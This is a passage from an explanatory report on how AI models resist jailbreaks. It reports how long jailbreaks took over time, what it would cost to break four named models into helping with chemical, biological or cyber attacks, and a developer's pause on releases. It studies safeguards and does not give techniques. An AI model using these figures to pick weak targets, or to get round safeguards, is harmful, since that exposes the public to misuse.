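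In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports that the time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. The improvement was uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Developers have evidently put most of their effort into a few very dangerous subjects, and errors remain common elsewhere. Models' capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

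The gap between developers was still wide in July 2026. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what it would cost to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. A successful attack on either of those two would cost more than the testers spent, but the tests don't show how much more.

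The time to a first failure could rise 40-fold simply because every attempt became 40 times less likely to succeed, even if the exponent stayed the same and every request could still be broken with enough attempts. Testers would have to publish the share of requests still unbroken at several testing budgets to show a more lasting improvement.

Anthropic said on November 30, 2026, that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely, and that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards they build and how they test them.

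A pause of this kind can happen even if a developer's filters haven't become worse. A harmful answer from a more capable model can do more damage, so the answer's true value V is lower and passing it is a larger error. A filter with the same failure rate can therefore be acceptable for one model and inadequate for the next.
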